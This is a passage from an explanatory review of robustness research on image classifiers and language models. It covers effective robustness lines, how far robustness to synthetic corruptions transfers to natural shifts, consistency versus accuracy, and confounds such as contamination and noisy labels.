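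Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how such lines arise. Two classes of data form two round clouds of points, and a classifier draws a flat boundary between them. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and the spread of each cloud by $\gamma$. If $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shifted}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{clean}})$$

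The factor is the same for every classifier, so all of them lie on one line. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, one classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 81.5% and another's from 60% to 57.0%. Both have an effective robustness of 0. The absolute drop and the retention ratio both make the weaker one look more robust, although the shift affects the two in the same way.

In this model the clouds may also move in a random direction. With thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to run nearly parallel to any given boundary, so the movement hardly affects accuracy. That argument fails for worst-case attacks, because the attacker chooses the direction after seeing the classifiers. Models with the same clean accuracy can therefore perform differently under these attacks.

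The line also fits poorly if the noise has a different structure from the data. Neighbouring pixels in a photo usually resemble each other, but ordinary random noise changes each pixel independently. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations as the CIFAR-10 photos, the line's $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which a model has to find tumours, there was no useful linear relationship between accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the training images and accuracy at a new hospital. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove this variation, and strong changes to the training images only reduced it. A hospital choosing between such models would have to test them on its own images.

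When models' accuracy under new conditions has a linear relationship with their ordinary accuracy, testers may be able to use that relationship without labelled data from the new conditions. In 2022, Baek, Jiang and colleagues found that whenever accuracy follows this linear pattern, the rate at which two neural networks agree with each other also follows a linear pattern. Measuring agreement doesn't require correct answers, so a tester can first look for a trend in unlabelled images.

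### From artificial perturbations to natural shifts

Artificial corruptions would be a convenient substitute for natural shifts if models that resist one also resisted the other. Taori and colleagues tested this by correlating models' effective robustness to each. They left out the standard models, which lie close to the line by design. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect transfer, and 0 would mean none.

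| Natural shift | Average of image corruptions | Average of adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst of similar frames | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst of similar frames | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

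Taori and colleagues conclude that there is often "little to no transfer". This fits the results for the photo collections but not those for the videos. The adversarial results for similar frames are plausible, since both tests measure whether a model gives the same answer when an image changes slightly, but they come with the loss of overall accuracy described above.

The correlation for ImageNetV2 may also be low because the models in the study differed little in effective robustness on it. Their values ranged only from about −1.4 to 2.1 points, and most were within one point of the line. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 photos, so chance alone could move a model by a few tenths of a point. With so little real variation, even a good substitute would have a modest correlation.

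Individual models make the same point more directly. DeepAugment and AugMix are training methods that alter the training photos in artificial ways.

| Model and training | Clean | Corrupted | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 49.7% | −0.3 |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 79.9% | 65.6% | +0.3 |
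| ResNeXt-101, a billion Instagram photos | 82.7% | 60.8% | +1.6 |

Training on altered photos raised ResNeXt-101's accuracy on corrupted images by 15.9 points, but raised its effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a natural shift, by only 0.6 points. Training on Instagram photos raised them by 11.1 and 1.9 points, respectively. A team that chose between the two methods by accuracy on corrupted images would have picked the one that added less effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

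The result depends on the distribution shift. On ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, a model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. The best model trained on extra data had 29.1 points.

Training a model on a type of image change does not necessarily improve its effective robustness, even when resistance to that change correlates with it. Resistance to brightness changes correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 at 0.56 when the altered images were saved as JPEGs, but at only 0.34 when the program applied the change directly. Yet a ResNet-50 trained on photos with altered brightness had an effective robustness of −0.3, about the same as one trained without them.

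More data helped most often, but not always. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million Google images as the EfficientNet had an effective robustness of −0.2. When Taori and colleagues trained models on fractions of ImageNet as small as 1/32, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. They suspect that the variety or quality of the data matters as well as the amount.

These classifiers date from 2020 or earlier, and the correlations may differ for models trained on much of the internet. The newer evidence covers narrower questions but is mostly consistent with the finding that artificial and natural robustness can diverge. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) tracked both kinds as models adapted to a new task. Resistance to adversarial attacks often peaked and then declined, while accuracy on pictures in another style, such as clip art instead of photos, rose and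 then levelled off. In both sets of experiments in the study of road users' paths, mixing several kinds of alteration into the training data only marginally improved results on a new dataset.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites a benchmark of ten real-world datasets on which large gaps remained even for methods that excelled on synthetic tasks. It also cites an earlier comparison of 14 training algorithms, in which most of the gains their inventors had reported came from inconsistent testing.

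### Consistency as a by-product of accuracy

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues make a stronger claim for language models, arguing that robustness follows from mastering a task and so deserves less separate study. They tested nine open models on six datasets, with 100 questions from each. The datasets ranged from IMDB film reviews, which the models label as positive or negative, to the very hard science questions of GPQA.

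Every question came in 24 configurations, which combined two wordings, two numbers of solved examples, two temperatures (settings for how random the model's output is) and three noise conditions. The noise conditions were no noise, spaces replaced with other characters such as tabs, and 70 random characters added to each end of the prompt. This gave 129,600 answers. Answers to a question counted as consistent only if all 24 agreed.

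Average accuracy ranged from 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDB, and consistency rose with it. Across the 54 model-dataset pairs, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency, and each extra point of performance was associated with about 1.05 more points of consistency. ToRR, the benchmark of questions about tables, showed a similar pattern, with a dataset-level correlation of 0.91. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that very high performance on a task reliably indicates consistency, and that models are ready for use on older tasks that researchers have abandoned as too easy.

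High accuracy limits how inconsistent a model can be, but only loosely when each question is tested in so many configurations. A model with 97% accuracy gives 72 wrong answers out of 2,400 across the 100 questions. If each wrong answer fell on a different question, 72 questions would count as inconsistent, and consistency would be only 28%. On IMDB, the models' consistency was between 81% and 94%, far above this minimum.

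Ashury-Tahan and colleagues address the objection with a random baseline, which assumes that a model has the same chance of success on every answer. The baseline predicts consistency of only 33% to 54% on IMDB. The models also beat it on the other datasets, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where the average margin is 62.9 points.

This shows that arithmetic alone doesn't produce the high scores, but the baseline is easy to beat because it treats all questions as equally hard. Suppose a model always solves 70% of the questions and is right half of the time on the rest. Its accuracy is 85% and its consistency about 70%, while the baseline is $0.85^{24}$, or 2%. A second model that always solves 85% and always gives the same wrong answers to the rest has the same accuracy but a consistency of 100%. Both are far above the baseline, although the second is much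 more stable. On four of the six datasets, accuracy is below 80% and the baseline is practically zero, so beating it means very little.

The 92.4% is also high largely because the datasets differ widely in difficulty, which raises or lowers performance and consistency together. Within a single dataset, where a user would be choosing between models, performance can be a poor guide to consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report the clearest exceptions. On BoolQ, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in performance, but their consistency was 78% and 56%. With 100 questions, that 22-point gap is more than three times its standard error. On MMLU, a six-point gap in performance came with a 40-point gap in consistency. The overall trend would predict consistency gaps of about one and six points.

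The main analysis averages performance over all 24 configurations instead of measuring accuracy on one clean prompt. A model that random characters confuse therefore loses both performance and consistency, which strengthens the link between them. The effect is probably small, since average accuracy differed little between configurations. But a tester who has run only one clean prompt has less information than the study's predictor contains.

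The evidence supports using accuracy as a first guess at stability, particularly when comparing tasks, but it doesn't justify skipping the robustness test when choosing between two models with similar accuracy. Even on IMDB, a task the models had mastered, between 6% and 19% of the reviews received at least two different labels. The study included no commercial models. Brittlebench tested some and found measurable losses when the wording changed, though on questions that those models had not mastered.

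### Why contradictory inputs are a separate matter

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues limit their conclusions to changes that preserve meaning, and they explicitly exclude other changes and strong adversarial attacks. CounterCount therefore doesn't refute their claim, even though its models did well on ordinary pictures and badly on edited ones.

For the same reason, the claim can't be extended to contradictory inputs. A model that answers "four" whenever it is asked how many legs a dog has would count as accurate and robust by their measures, but it would be wrong about every five-legged dog.

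More training data doesn't necessarily remove a model's reliance on texture, even when it improves robustness scores. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, compared ResNeXt-101 with a version trained on Instagram photos. The Instagram version had a lower mean corruption error (51.7, down from 66.6) and substantially higher accuracy on ImageNet-A. Orhan also tested the models on pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People almost always go by the shape, and score 95.9 on a scale of shape bias. Training on the Instagram photos raised the model's score only from 25.9 to 39.1, and the largest model in the family reached 42.8.

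In principle, researchers could also calculate effective robustness for contradictory inputs by fitting accuracy on edited pictures to accuracy on ordinary ones. They would need models whose ordinary scores vary widely. When those scores cluster near the maximum, as they did for most policies in LIBERO-MOR, a difference of a point or two predicts little about how the models will rank after a perturbation.

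### When a fitted trend misleads

Effective robustness can mislead when a model's training data contain the test. If the model has memorised answers to the clean test, its clean score is too high, and so is the shifted score expected from it. Suppose a standard model scores 80% on the clean test and 66.7% under the shift that halves the odds of a correct answer. Memorising some of the clean test might raise the 80% to 90% without changing the 66.7%. The expected shifted score is then 81.8%, so the model's effective robustness appears to be −15.1 points. If the training data instead contain the shifted test, the model appears robust only because it has seen the answers.

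Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that exact copies of 24 different versions are unlikely to be in the training data, and that memorisation would favour the original wording. They found no such preference. This argument addresses word-for-word recall, but a model that has learned the answer to an old question could still recognise the question in a paraphrase, and would then be both accurate and consistent. IMDB and BoolQ, the two datasets with the highest consistency, date from 2011 and 2019.

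Overlap in format can have a similar effect. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) compared ways of training a model to handle differently worded prompt templates. Training on many templates clearly helped when the test reused them, but the paper attributes most of that advantage to the model having already seen the templates. Its tests with new tasks and new templates were harder and more informative. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), a study of a collection of fake news articles, recommends a simple check of how well a program does with information that should not be enough, such as the articles' metadata. If the program does well, researchers should examine the benchmark before they examine any model.

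A model's effective robustness depends on the choice of reference models. Model H had an effective robustness of 8.3 points because the reference models lost half of their odds. With reference models that lost only a quarter, the expected score at 80% would be 75%, and H's effective robustness would be 0 even though H itself had not changed.

On photos from wildlife cameras, Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on wildlife photos. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained only on ImageNet also followed their own line and lost less accuracy. Today's large models are trained on different and often undisclosed data, so it is hard to say which of them share a baseline.

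The choice of test images can also bend the line. ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so the bend falls at ResNet-50's accuracy. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that point each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A single straight line would fit many of the models poorly, so Taori and colleagues fitted one on each side of the bend.

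Accuracy may be the wrong measure to plot if the shift changes how common each answer is. If 90% of a wildlife camera's new photos are empty, a model that always answers "empty" is 90% accurate. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) therefore also plots a form of the F1 score that gives rare and common classes equal weight.

**Noisy labels.** Under some conditions, models with higher clean accuracy have lower accuracy after the shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this effect with satellite images in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. They used a training set in which the region of the world partly predicted the object in the picture, and corrupted the labels with a probability of 50%. They trained more than 400 models. Among those that had fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher clean accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. The relationship was positive when the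 labels were correct, and positive but weaker when training stopped before the models memorised the noise.

To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use details that have nothing to do with the object. Each detail may have a tiny influence, and on clean data the influences mostly cancel out. Suppose a model gives the right answer by a margin of 1 and gives each irrelevant detail a weight of 0.05. If a shift in the data moves each detail by 0.5 in a harmful direction, each one reduces the margin by 0.025. Ten details reduce it by 0.25, which leaves the answer unchanged, but fifty reduce it by 1.25, which is enough to change the answer.

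A larger dataset with the same share of wrong labels contains more wrong labels for a model to memorise. In a simplified version of the experiment, more data always raised clean accuracy, but it lowered shifted accuracy when some labels were wrong. A team that compared its models only on clean data would have missed that drop.
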